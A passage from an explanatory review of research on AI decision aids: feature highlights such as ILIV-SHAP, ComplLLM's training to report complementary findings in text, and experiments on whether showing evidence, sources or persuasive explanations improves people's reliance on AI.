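The highlights can't have taught participants how to interpret Feature Y. A person who learns that the value 160 is important still doesn't know whether it refers to the plot, the street or something else. In the faked videos, by contrast, a highlight on a flickering face would prompt people to look again at something they could judge for themselves.

A participant could still have used the highlights on X and Y in two ways. They could conclude that the model had extra information and move further towards its prediction. Or they could adjust more precisely, by adding the model's contributions for just those two features to their first guess. Someone who had valued the example house at $160,000 without knowing what X and Y meant could add $7,000 and $31,700 and arrive at $198,700. SHAP supplies the amounts, and the highlights would show which of them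 the first guess had left out.

These strategies lead to very different answers. In the first, the participant moves part of the way towards $286,100, depending on how much they trust the AI. In the second, they keep their own view of the fireplace and the garage and correct only for what they couldn't see. Comparing the revision with the highlighted amounts for each house would help show which strategy participants used.

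Trust could explain the results with both models. Highlights on features that meant nothing to participants were a sign that the model had an advantage. The second model's highlights could fall only on features participants had already considered, such as the year of construction. Some participants may have concluded that this model had no more information than they did and stayed closer to their first guesses. Doing so would have been a mistake, because a model can weigh the same facts better than a person, and following the second model's unexplained predictions reduced errors by 6.33%.

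If this is right, the highlights worked as a message about the model as a whole. A single sentence might have the same effect, such as "This model uses two facts about the house that you can't interpret." The hotel-review experiment supports that possibility, because a fixed statement of the AI's accuracy helped participants more than any explanation of individual reviews.

### Comparisons the experiment left out

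No group saw such a sentence, and none saw random highlights. Random heatmaps had produced about two thirds of the gain from real ones on the hotel reviews, so a placebo is an important check here too. The simplest placebo explanation is that any highlighting makes people follow the AI more. The loss with the second model counts against this, because the two models were equally accurate and the effect should have increased the gains with both. But random highlights might still help with the first model, for example by falling on Feature Y by chance or by making participants read the SHAP scores more carefully.

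The experiment also had no condition that showed highlights without SHAP scores, so we can't tell whether the highlights were useful by themselves or only because they picked out amounts from the SHAP table. If they work alone, a display could show a short list of overlooked features instead of the table.

In the paper's example screens, the highlighted versions also list the features in a different order from ordinary SHAP and add a note under the table explaining what the highlights mean. Ordinary SHAP lists the features in a fixed order, with X and Y at the bottom, while one highlighted version for the first model puts Feature Y at the top. Moving Feature Y to the top, or adding the note, might have had some of the same effect without any colour.

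### Complementary information by design

Guo and colleagues say that they built complementary information into the task as a proof of concept. They hid the meaning of two features so that participants couldn't use them, and they knew in advance where the first model would have an advantage. This is a sensible way to find out whether highlights can ever work, but it also makes the task easier than most real ones in at least two respects.

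First, participants all understood the same features and none understood Feature Y, so a highlight based on the average person suited everyone. Doctors will overlook different features depending on their training and experience, so highlights based on an average will be wrong for some of them.

Second, participants had no information about a house beyond what was on the screen, which the model also had. By contrast, an estate agent who has walked through the house may know about damp in the cellar, and a doctor may have learned something by talking to the patient. Guo and colleagues say future studies should examine cases in which the person or the AI has information that the other lacks. In such cases, highlights that make people rely more on the model could do harm if people disregard what only they know.

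The method also assumes that people could, in principle, make ideal use of what it highlights. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the benchmark for a less capable agent, such as one who always moves further towards an answer when the AI is more confident in it. A feature whose value depends on subtle exceptions would then score lower, and the highlights would concentrate on features people could realistically use.

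### Faults inherited from SHAP

ILIV-SHAP divides a different quantity than SHAP does, but it uses the same method of division and so has the same problems. The best-known problem involves related features. Suppose a model uses only the umbrella forecast. A dark sky makes a "rain" forecast more likely, so revealing the sky changes the model's expected prediction. On a dark day with a "dry" forecast, the formula above gives the sky a score of +4.2 percentage points, although the model never used it. Someone who reads SHAP scores as a list of the features the model used would be misled.

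Other versions of SHAP avoid this by filling in the hidden features with values from unrelated cases. They then have to run the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a tiny house with a three-car garage, and nobody knows whether its predictions for such houses are meaningful.

Sharing out credit can hide useful information when features duplicate each other. If the display for the sky-watcher also included a second copy of the forecast, each copy would get 6.75 points instead of 13.5. A designer who highlights only features with at least 10 points would then highlight neither copy, and the sky-watcher would miss the forecast, which is the only thing worth knowing.

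Conversely, a display that highlights positive scores can mark information as valuable when the person has nothing to gain. Suppose someone who never carries an umbrella sees a clear sky and a "rain" forecast. The chance of rain is 20%, so leaving the umbrella at home is right and the model's prediction has no value for this person. But someone using the forecast alone would take the umbrella, and also considering the sky would correct that mistake. ILIV-SHAP therefore gives the forecast −10.2 points and the sky +10.2.

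Developers have many versions of SHAP to choose from and little agreement on which to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on four datasets about financial and other risks, and then in a realistic fraud-detection task in which professional analysts reviewed 3,735 cases. None of the eight improved the analysts' performance, which agrees with the result for plain SHAP on house prices, but the explanations consistently made the analysts more confident in their decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that the measures researchers normally use to compare explanations without human participants were not enough to predict how the explanations would affect people. ILIV-SHAP scores are also calculated without human participants, and so far one experiment has tested whether people benefit from them.

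## Can a language model learn to report what a recommendation leaves out?

ILIV-SHAP can only highlight features that someone has already put in a table. Much of what people consult before a decision is text, such as a radiologist's report or a referee's review of a scientific paper, and nobody has listed in advance what it might contain. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation, from an AI or from people, and pick out the findings that would improve on that recommendation.

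In the paper's medical example, an image model produces a risk score for cardiac dysfunction from a chest X-ray, and the text is the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. Suppose 70 patients all have a risk score of 40%, 28 of them have the disease, and a correct answer gets 1 point and a wrong one 0. Based on the risk score alone, the best answer is "no disease" for everyone, which is right for 42 patients. The reports include two findings that might help, heart size and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

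| Report | Patients | With disease | Chance of disease | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 20 | 13 | 65% | Disease |
| No effusion | 50 | 15 | 30% | No disease |
| Enlarged heart | 35 | 15 | 43% | No disease |
| Normal heart | 35 | 13 | 37% | No disease |

Someone who also knows about effusion can be right for 48 patients instead of 42. Knowing only the size of the heart changes no answers, perhaps because the image shows the heart and the image model's score already reflects its size. For these patients, the trained model should therefore report the effusion and leave the heart out, even though an enlarged heart may be a textbook sign of the disease.

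### How the training works

Guo and colleagues train the model in five steps:

1. **List the possible findings.** A reference language model reads the training texts and names the findings that bear on the decision. For X-ray reports, each name records whether the report describes the finding as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers drop names that come up rarely.
2. **Estimate how the findings relate to the state.** A regression starts from the recommendation and adds whichever finding most improves its predictions, until no finding improves them enough. It then tries pairs of the chosen findings in the same way.
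3. **Choose the findings for each text.** The target is the smallest set that improves the best attainable decision. For many texts, this set may be empty.
4. **Fine-tune.** A small open model, Qwen3-8B, trains on these sets as the correct answers.
5. **Apply reinforcement learning.** The model writes 12 different lists for each text, a reward scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write lists like those that scored well.

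In the second step, the regression pairs only findings that were each useful on their own. It would therefore miss two findings that matter only in combination, like the two coins in the XOR example.

The fourth step includes written reasoning as well as lists. A language model is given the correct findings for a report and writes a justification for them, with quotations. If the report contains other signs of heart trouble, the model is instructed to state that the risk score is assumed to reflect them already. The regression supports this assumption only on average, so it may be false for a particular patient. The trained model's reasoning is therefore a weaker guide than its list of findings, which the regression selected.

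### What earns a reward

The reward is complementary information, which is how much the findings improve the best attainable decision compared with having the recommendation alone. Among patients with a score of 40% and an effusion, "no disease" would be right 35% of the time and "disease" 65%, so reporting the effusion gives a reward of 0.30, while reporting only the enlarged heart gives none.

The model also gets no reward for a finding that the text does not support. Without this rule, it could learn to infer from the whole report that a patient was probably ill, and then write "effusion" because that word is often rewarded. Its findings would then encode its prediction that the patient is ill, and a doctor who looked for the effusion in the report would not find it.

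The model earns a reward for an empty list when nothing in the text would change the decision. For example, if the risk score is 95%, an effusion might raise the chance of disease to 98%, but the answer is "disease" in both cases. If the model were rewarded only for findings, it would learn to list something every time. In the house-price experiment, highlights seemed to make people's estimates worse when the AI had no information that they lacked, so learning when to list nothing could matter a good deal.

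The reference model also determines which findings a text supports. If it misses a mention of effusion, the reward counts a correct report of that effusion as fabricated.

### A test with planted findings

With real data, nobody knows which findings a recommendation has missed, so Guo and colleagues first built a test case where they knew. They fitted a formula that predicts cardiac dysfunction from 11 findings in X-ray reports and treated its yes-or-no answer as the true state. The recommendation came from a model that had no access to two of the 11 findings, effusion and edema (fluid in the lungs). A good method should report those two, and only for the patients who have them.

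The trained model had an F1 score of 0.67 on this test. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of correct findings that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1. The same Qwen3-8B model without this training scored 0.42, or 0.38 when the prompt included three worked examples.

HypotheSAEs, a method that ignores the recommendation, also scored 0.38. It breaks each text into recurring patterns with a sparse autoencoder, uses a regression to select those that best predict the outcome, and asks a language model to describe them in words (described in Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*).

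All the methods could name findings that resembled effusion and edema. They differed mainly in whether they reported these findings for the right patients, and training improved this. The trained model still made many mistakes, even though the problem was much simpler than a real one. Across the dataset, it reported 16 different findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, which the recommendation already took into account.

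### Three real datasets

Guo and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of three real decisions. The percentages below show the accuracy of the recommendation alone and the best accuracy possible when it is combined with each method's findings.

| Text | Recommendation | State | Recommendation alone | With HypotheSAEs | With ComplLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Image model's risk score | Cardiac dysfunction | 81.9% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
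| Chatbot conversation | Ratings by one group of people | Majority vote of all raters | 84.7% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Reviews of a scientific paper | Verdict of the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash | Whether the conference accepted the paper | 62.7% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

ComplLLM was the only method to produce readable findings that clearly improved on the recommendation in all three. On the scientific papers, its findings were about novelty, experiments and clarity, while HypotheSAEs picked out topics such as diffusion models.

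Guo and colleagues also report that ComplLLM identified a broader set of useful findings than HypotheSAEs, for example 12 compared with six in the X-ray reports. The count of 12 is generous because it includes "cardiomegaly", "cardiac enlargement" and "cardiac silhouette enlargement", which are nearly the same thing.

A cardiologist and an internist discussed six patients' cases with the researchers and mostly agreed that the findings made sense. The cardiologist pointed out that the model had missed one patient's history of heart problems. This may be because the prompt for drawing up the list asks for radiological findings. The internist thought that the findings in another case were consistent with the risk score but might not add to it.

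Both physicians objected to a finding that combined the absence of effusion with the absence of pneumothorax, or air around the lung, because pneumothorax has little to do with cardiac dysfunction. Yet the absence of pneumothorax improved accuracy more than any other finding in this dataset. The regression may have picked up a reporting habit, such as radiologists mentioning pneumothorax more often for some kinds of patient. Such a finding has information value even though a doctor has no reason to trust it.

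The physicians liked the idea overall. They thought it could help them list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the cardiologist thought it could help emergency doctors with less training in cardiology. The interviews did not measure whether the tool improved diagnoses.

### An experiment on content moderation

To get evidence about decisions, Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 232 people in the United States. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last response was toxic. They earned $3 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

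The conversations came from DICES, a dataset in which many people rated each conversation. The majority vote of all raters served as the correct answer. The recommendation was the rating given by the largest demographic group of raters, Asian millennial women with a college degree or higher.

Every participant worked through four blocks of seven conversations, with a different kind of help in each block, and the order of the blocks varied between participants. In one block they had only the conversation and the recommendation. In another they also saw patterns from HypotheSAEs, such as "contains explicit insults or profanity". In the ComplLLM block they saw a finding, such as "promotes violence", with a short excerpt and a sentence of explanation. In the remaining block they saw a bare "toxic" or "not toxic" label from a benchmark model, another copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had fine-tuned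 to predict the answer directly.

| Help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the recommendation | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| HypotheSAEs patterns | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| ComplLLM findings | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| Benchmark model's label | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

The gain of 11 percentage points is large for this field, and the statistics are sounder than those for the house prices because they account for differences between participants and between conversations. The findings helped some people much more than others. If the benefits follow the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, about one participant in six would do worse with the findings than without them.

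### Why did the direct predictions not help?

The benchmark model's label was the most informative help available. An ideal agent would have gained at least as much from it as from the findings, but participants gained nothing from it.

Participants seem to have ignored the label. If it was right about 85% of the time, someone who agreed with it on a random 47% of conversations would score 48%, as participants did. In the hotel-review experiment, people with heatmaps agreed with the AI on more than 70% of reviews. Perhaps people are less willing to accept an AI's judgment of what is toxic than of which reviews are fake.

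Unlike an ideal agent, a participant doesn't know how often the label matches the majority vote. The theory only sets an upper limit on what people can gain, so the result is consistent with it. But the result is a strong reason not to choose a display by its information value alone, which here would have meant picking the label over the findings.

A finding requires less trust from the reader, because someone who sees "promotes violence" and an excerpt can read the excerpt and decide whether it does. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can check them, although checking the finding does not settle whether most raters would call the response toxic. The model derives the finding from the conversation and the recommendation, which people already had, so the finding can only have helped them use that information or taught them something about how the raters judged.

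### What participants may have learned

The second possibility deserves attention because unaided accuracy was only 60.9%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The recommendation matched the majority vote on 84.7% of the test conversations, so if the 28 conversations were typical, participants could have scored far higher by copying the recommendation.

They may not have been typical, or participants may have disregarded the recommendation or not always seen it. Guo and colleagues write that the recommendation appeared in every condition, but their example screen for the condition without extra help shows only the conversation and the questions.

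A score near 50% is also strange because most voters in a two-way vote are in the majority, so on average they agree with it more than half the time. Participants did no better than chance at predicting the majority vote of people like them.

The wording of the question could explain this. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and the promotion of brands or celebrities. A single "yes" made the response unsafe in the overall rating. Participants in the new experiment judged whether a response was "toxic", and many people would not use that word for a polite reply that repeats a false theory about vaccines.

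ComplLLM's four useful findings in this dataset were promoting violence, spreading misinformation or conspiracy theories, offering a safe alternative, and using oblique or profane language. Anyone who saw the misinformation finding could guess that misinformation counted as toxic. The HypotheSAEs patterns gave less guidance about the definition of toxicity, and a label alone gives none. One pattern, scepticism about vaccines, may have suggested to some participants that false claims counted. But only two of the patterns had any value. One was about insults, which everyone recognizes as toxic, and the other was whether the text mentions "he" or "him" in connection with someone's actions.

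The size of the gain also implies that much of it came from something other than correcting the recommendation. Guo and colleagues estimate that the findings can add about 3 percentage points to what an ideal agent gets from the recommendation, but participants gained 11. Testing a group that had only read the raters' definition of "unsafe" beforehand would show how much of the gain came from learning the rules.

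The displays also differed in form. Only the ComplLLM findings came with an excerpt and an explanatory sentence, either of which might help people regardless of the finding. A fairer comparison would have shown findings from the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same format. Another would have used HypotheSAEs, modified to account for the recommendation. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of change is feasible. They altered the selection step to look for patterns that hold within groups the researcher specifies, such as bills on the same topic. In a test with planted differences that were rare in the data, this raised the F1 score from 0.23 to 0.53.

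Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether the findings, as they were meant to, helped people catch the recommendation's mistakes. For example, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave raters three possible answers from an AI, each with a short rationale, on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. These raters were 61.7% accurate, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. But on the questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

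### Helping a language model review papers

Guo and colleagues also tested whether ComplLLM's findings could help another language model predict which scientific papers a conference had accepted. The model was right 76.6% of the time when given the paper and its human reviews, and 78.9% of the time when also given the findings.

The findings came from reviews that the model already had, so an ideal agent would have gained nothing from them. The model evidently did not make full use of the reviews. ComplLLM had trained on about 3,000 past decisions and could have learned, for example, that complaints about novelty lead to more rejections than complaints about clarity. Guo and colleagues suggest that ComplLLM puts such statistical knowledge into a form other decision-makers can use, and that a model trained on the same decisions might benefit less from the findings.

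The reported margins of error, under one percentage point, look too small, because with about 1,000 test papers, chance alone would give a margin of about 2.5 points on each figure. Both figures come from the same papers, so the difference between them could still be real, but it is less certain than the margins imply. The test measures agreement with the conference's decision. The people who made that decision had the reviews, so a finding can predict it well without being much evidence of how good the paper is.

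### Using a majority vote as the truth

The content-moderation experiment has a similar difficulty. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES because they objected to treating safety as having a single correct answer. They recruited raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups, and kept every rating so that researchers could study the disagreements. In the part with expert labels, the experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the experts considered the response unsafe and the majority did not.

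Higher accuracy in the experiment therefore means closer agreement with the majority of raters. When Asian millennial women disagreed with that majority, the method treated their view as an error to correct. A company that wants to know which responses a particular group finds harmful would need to define the state differently, and the same training could then select quite different findings.

### Rare findings and changing conditions

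The first training step drops findings that appear fewer than 20 times in the X-ray reports and paper reviews, or fewer than 10 times in the conversations. The regression needs enough examples to estimate what a finding means, but a rare finding may be the one a doctor most needs to hear about. Guo and colleagues found that the discarded findings would have had almost no effect on average accuracy.

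Average accuracy is a poor test here because a finding that appears in 19 of 6,000 reports could raise it by at most 0.3 percentage points, even if the finding corrected a wrong diagnosis every time. That is smaller than the margin of error in the X-ray check.

The choice of reference model could matter too. When the researchers repeated the first step with the same model, the lists of findings overlapped by 89% to 98%. A different model might list different findings, so the researchers propose pooling lists from several models.

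Which information is complementary also depends on the recommendation. If a hospital replaces its image model with one that detects effusion reliably, ComplLLM will keep reporting effusions as if the risk score had missed them, and a doctor who raises the estimate each time will count the same evidence twice. People also change, and moderators who see "misinformation" flagged every day will start to notice it without help. Guo and colleagues suggest re-estimating the relationships from time to time, which requires new cases with known outcomes, but they have not yet tested how well this would work.

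## Does showing evidence work better than justifying an answer?

In the content-moderation experiment, a label alone did not help participants, but they did much better with a short finding and an excerpt they could check. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller had already proposed that AI systems should give people evidence instead of answers. He argues that most decision aids recommend an answer and then defend it, and that people tend either to ignore the advice or to follow it blindly.

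Miller compares two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Miller calls decision aids that work like Prudence "evaluative AI".

One argument for showing evidence instead of recommending an answer is that recommendations take control away from the person accountable for the decision. Another is that recommendations don't fit the way experts think. Experts tend to narrow a problem to a few possibilities by intuition and then look for evidence about each, and a recommendation can fix their attention on one too early. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about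 everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the screen shows three as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then do the same for the other conditions.

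Miller recommends showing evidence when decisions are important and infrequent and people have time to explore the options. Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

### What changes when the AI hides its answer?

Hiding the AI's answer can't help an ideal agent, who could always ignore it. The case for evaluative AI therefore depends on how real people react to recommendations, so it has to be tested with experiments.

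Evidence can also give the answer away. A common measure, the weight of evidence, compares how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [Pr(observation | hypothesis) / Pr(observation | not hypothesis)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the umbrella problem, a dark sky is three times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, so its weight is log 3, or +1.10. A "dry" forecast is four times as likely on a dry day as on a wet one, so its weight is −log 4, or −1.39. Adding both to the log of the prior odds of rain (30 to 70, or −0.85) gives −1.14, which converts to a 24% chance of rain.

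The weights add up like this only if the two signals are independent once the weather is known. Otherwise, the sum double-counts the information they share. Anyone who sees all the weights for every hypothesis can work out which answer the model favours and how close the alternatives are.

### Tests of evidence for and against

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house and one of three displays based on the weight of evidence.

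| Display | Score (lower is better) | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and the evidence about it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence without the answer | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, without the answer | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

Evidence about all three prices produced the best score and much less overreliance than the recommendation. However, the researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours any display that makes people agree with the AI less. Compared with the recommendation, the full evidence reduced agreement by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and 7 when it was right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the recommendation would produce more correct answers than the full evidence once the AI was right more than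 about 76% of the time.

The score is also hard to interpret because it is a Brier score for participants' confidence in their own answers, which penalizes a wrong answer only lightly if the participant was unsure of it. By the paper's formula, someone who guessed every time and gave each price a one-third chance would score about 0.22, better than any of the three groups. Seeing all the evidence may have made people more cautious without making them right more often.

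Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their decisions. Those who saw evidence about all three prices mentioned it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. For one house, however, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price and everyone chose it, but the true price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics, and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The five groups received no help, the AI's estimate, the evidence, both the estimate and the evidence, or buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. Kornowicz tested whether decisions were correct by scoring the estimates against the people's actual incomes. Participants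 engaged with the evidence only superficially, as Miller had feared. But with just four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A later experiment with 290 people, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), again found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

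The groups did make different mistakes. Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". They measured this with a threshold from signal detection theory, where 0 is neutral and a higher number means people need more evidence before saying yes. Without AI help, the threshold was about 1.16, and recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. If themes were present half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the ideal threshold would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it. So whether the shift is a bias depends on how often themes are present and how bad each kind of mistake is.

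### Clinicians and a graph

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool for clinicians that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. Three clinicians tried the tool with nine infants.

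The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked, but standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, and when asked what they wanted instead, they couldn't say. So the developers showed them only the risk estimate and waited for questions. For the first infant, the estimate matched the clinicians' own judgment and nobody asked anything. For the second, the model estimated a 1% risk while the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what in the video had led to the estimate.

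The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts where the estimate rose. With the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but was usually a coincidence if there were no other signs.

The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The model estimated a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said one clinician, who watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements. The results were poor. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

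Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI, although it came with an overall risk estimate, which is close to a recommendation. The graph directed experts to something they knew how to interpret, as a highlight on an X-ray does. The study recorded the clinicians' opinions and how they used the graph. The team was allowed to reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do, so the study could not test whether the tool improved treatment.

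### Checking an AI's verdict on a claim

In fact-checking, the evidence can be the documents that the AI used. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw a language model's verdict on each claim, its certainty, and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

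| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across all groups, participants used the prediction in 73% of the cases where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong, with no reliable difference between the types of explanation. They reported basing 67.8% of their decisions on the documents, more than on anything else, and 51.8% on the explanations, which came second.

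Every group had the documents, so these results can't establish that the documents helped people recognize the AI's mistakes. There were also only four correct and four wrong predictions, and some of the mistakes may have been easy to spot without reading anything. The written explanations clearly reduced how much people read, but this did not noticeably change how often they used wrong predictions.

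Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so the experiment measured their reliance on the AI, not whether they judged the claims correctly. In early trials, the researchers had asked people to judge the claims, but those participants concentrated on the documents and gave the AI little attention. The final version had no penalty for further research and paid everyone the same amount, so there is no benchmark for how often a participant should have asked for it.

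Participants also responded to cues that carried little information. They used the prediction 63% of the time when the model was more certain and 47% when it was less certain, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants trusted the ones with statistics.

### More persuasive explanations

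Language models can also argue for an answer without providing documents to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help. The 320 participants predicted either whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. In each of 20 cases, everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and afterward learned the correct answer. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

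Decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the experiment's groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and the persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, but they slowed people down.

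| Display | Participants who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

The differences between these shares are not statistically significant, and beating the AI did not require much skill. Someone who overruled a 70% accurate AI on one random case out of 20 and followed it on the rest would beat it 30% of the time.

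### Choosing which evidence people see

People might do better if a system chose which arguments to show them. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on predictions of income and of whether defendants would reoffend. Simple models recommended answers, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each feature of the case might have contributed to the recommendation. It had no access to the models' actual reasoning, and some of its analyses counted against the recommendation.

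In an initial experiment with 284 people, the analyses did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time in random order. The researchers then built a system to select them:

1. It learns from the initial experiment how each analysis is likely to affect a person's decision.
2. For a new case, it predicts what a person would decide alone and combines this with the model's recommendation to get a "target decision", which should be more accurate than either.
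3. It shows the analysis most likely to move the person towards the target, and repeats this until no further analysis would help.

In a second experiment, with 844 people, this selection reduced overreliance on both tasks and produced the highest accuracy. On the income task, it was significantly more accurate than every alternative except showing all the analyses. Li and colleagues also report significant gains on the reoffending task over every alternative except showing the recommendation alone, which is the most important comparison for deciding whether to add analyses.

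Participants who saw selected analyses read fewer than those who saw them in random order, about three per case instead of five on the income task. Reading less does not explain the improvement, because the selected analyses still worked better in a follow-up experiment where both groups saw the same number. The system also showed more evidence against the recommendation when it was wrong. On the income task, 51% of the selected analyses supported the recommendation when it was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong.

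This display gives people evidence on both sides, but unlike in Miller's proposal, the system has already chosen an answer and selects evidence to lead people to it. The selection therefore conveys information about the target decision, which is more accurate than the original recommendation. No group saw the target decision without the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments worked better than a corrected recommendation would have.

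Li and colleagues warn that the same method could steer people towards a bad target, for example by making them judge some groups of defendants more harshly. A person who sees only the selected arguments would find this hard to notice.

### Sources and rival answers

Chatbots increasingly cite sources, and several recent experiments have tested how this affects people's opinions of the answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about data. Compared with no explanation, citations that led to the steps of the analysis made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which also studies perceived accuracy and trust, points out that chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them.

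*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which reliance followed the same pattern as opinion. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. According to Warren and colleagues, participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers had checked that the sources were high quality. Sources that a chatbot picks itself might be less helpful.

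*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied doctors who used CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose, but they tended to follow advice that the citations appeared to support, even when it was wrong. This finding comes from only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support from citations. The researchers rated how well the citations seemed to support the advice instead of varying that support at random, so something else about those cases may have persuaded the doctors.

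Another way to avoid a single recommendation is to show the AI's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, although average accuracy did not fall in either case.

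The strongest support for showing evidence without a verdict comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). People checked whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with high-quality labels. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

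The researchers therefore left the other sentences to the AI and tested ten kinds of help for people checking these 280. Search results and selected quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. When displays added the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied too much on the AI. The AI's answers on the easier sentences, combined with those of people who saw only the evidence, were 91.3% accurate overall, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. This is complementary performance on a realistic task, though part of it comes from dividing up the work.

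As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence (search results and quotations) stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them hardest towards the AI's verdict made them less accurate.

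## When does relevant information fail to help?

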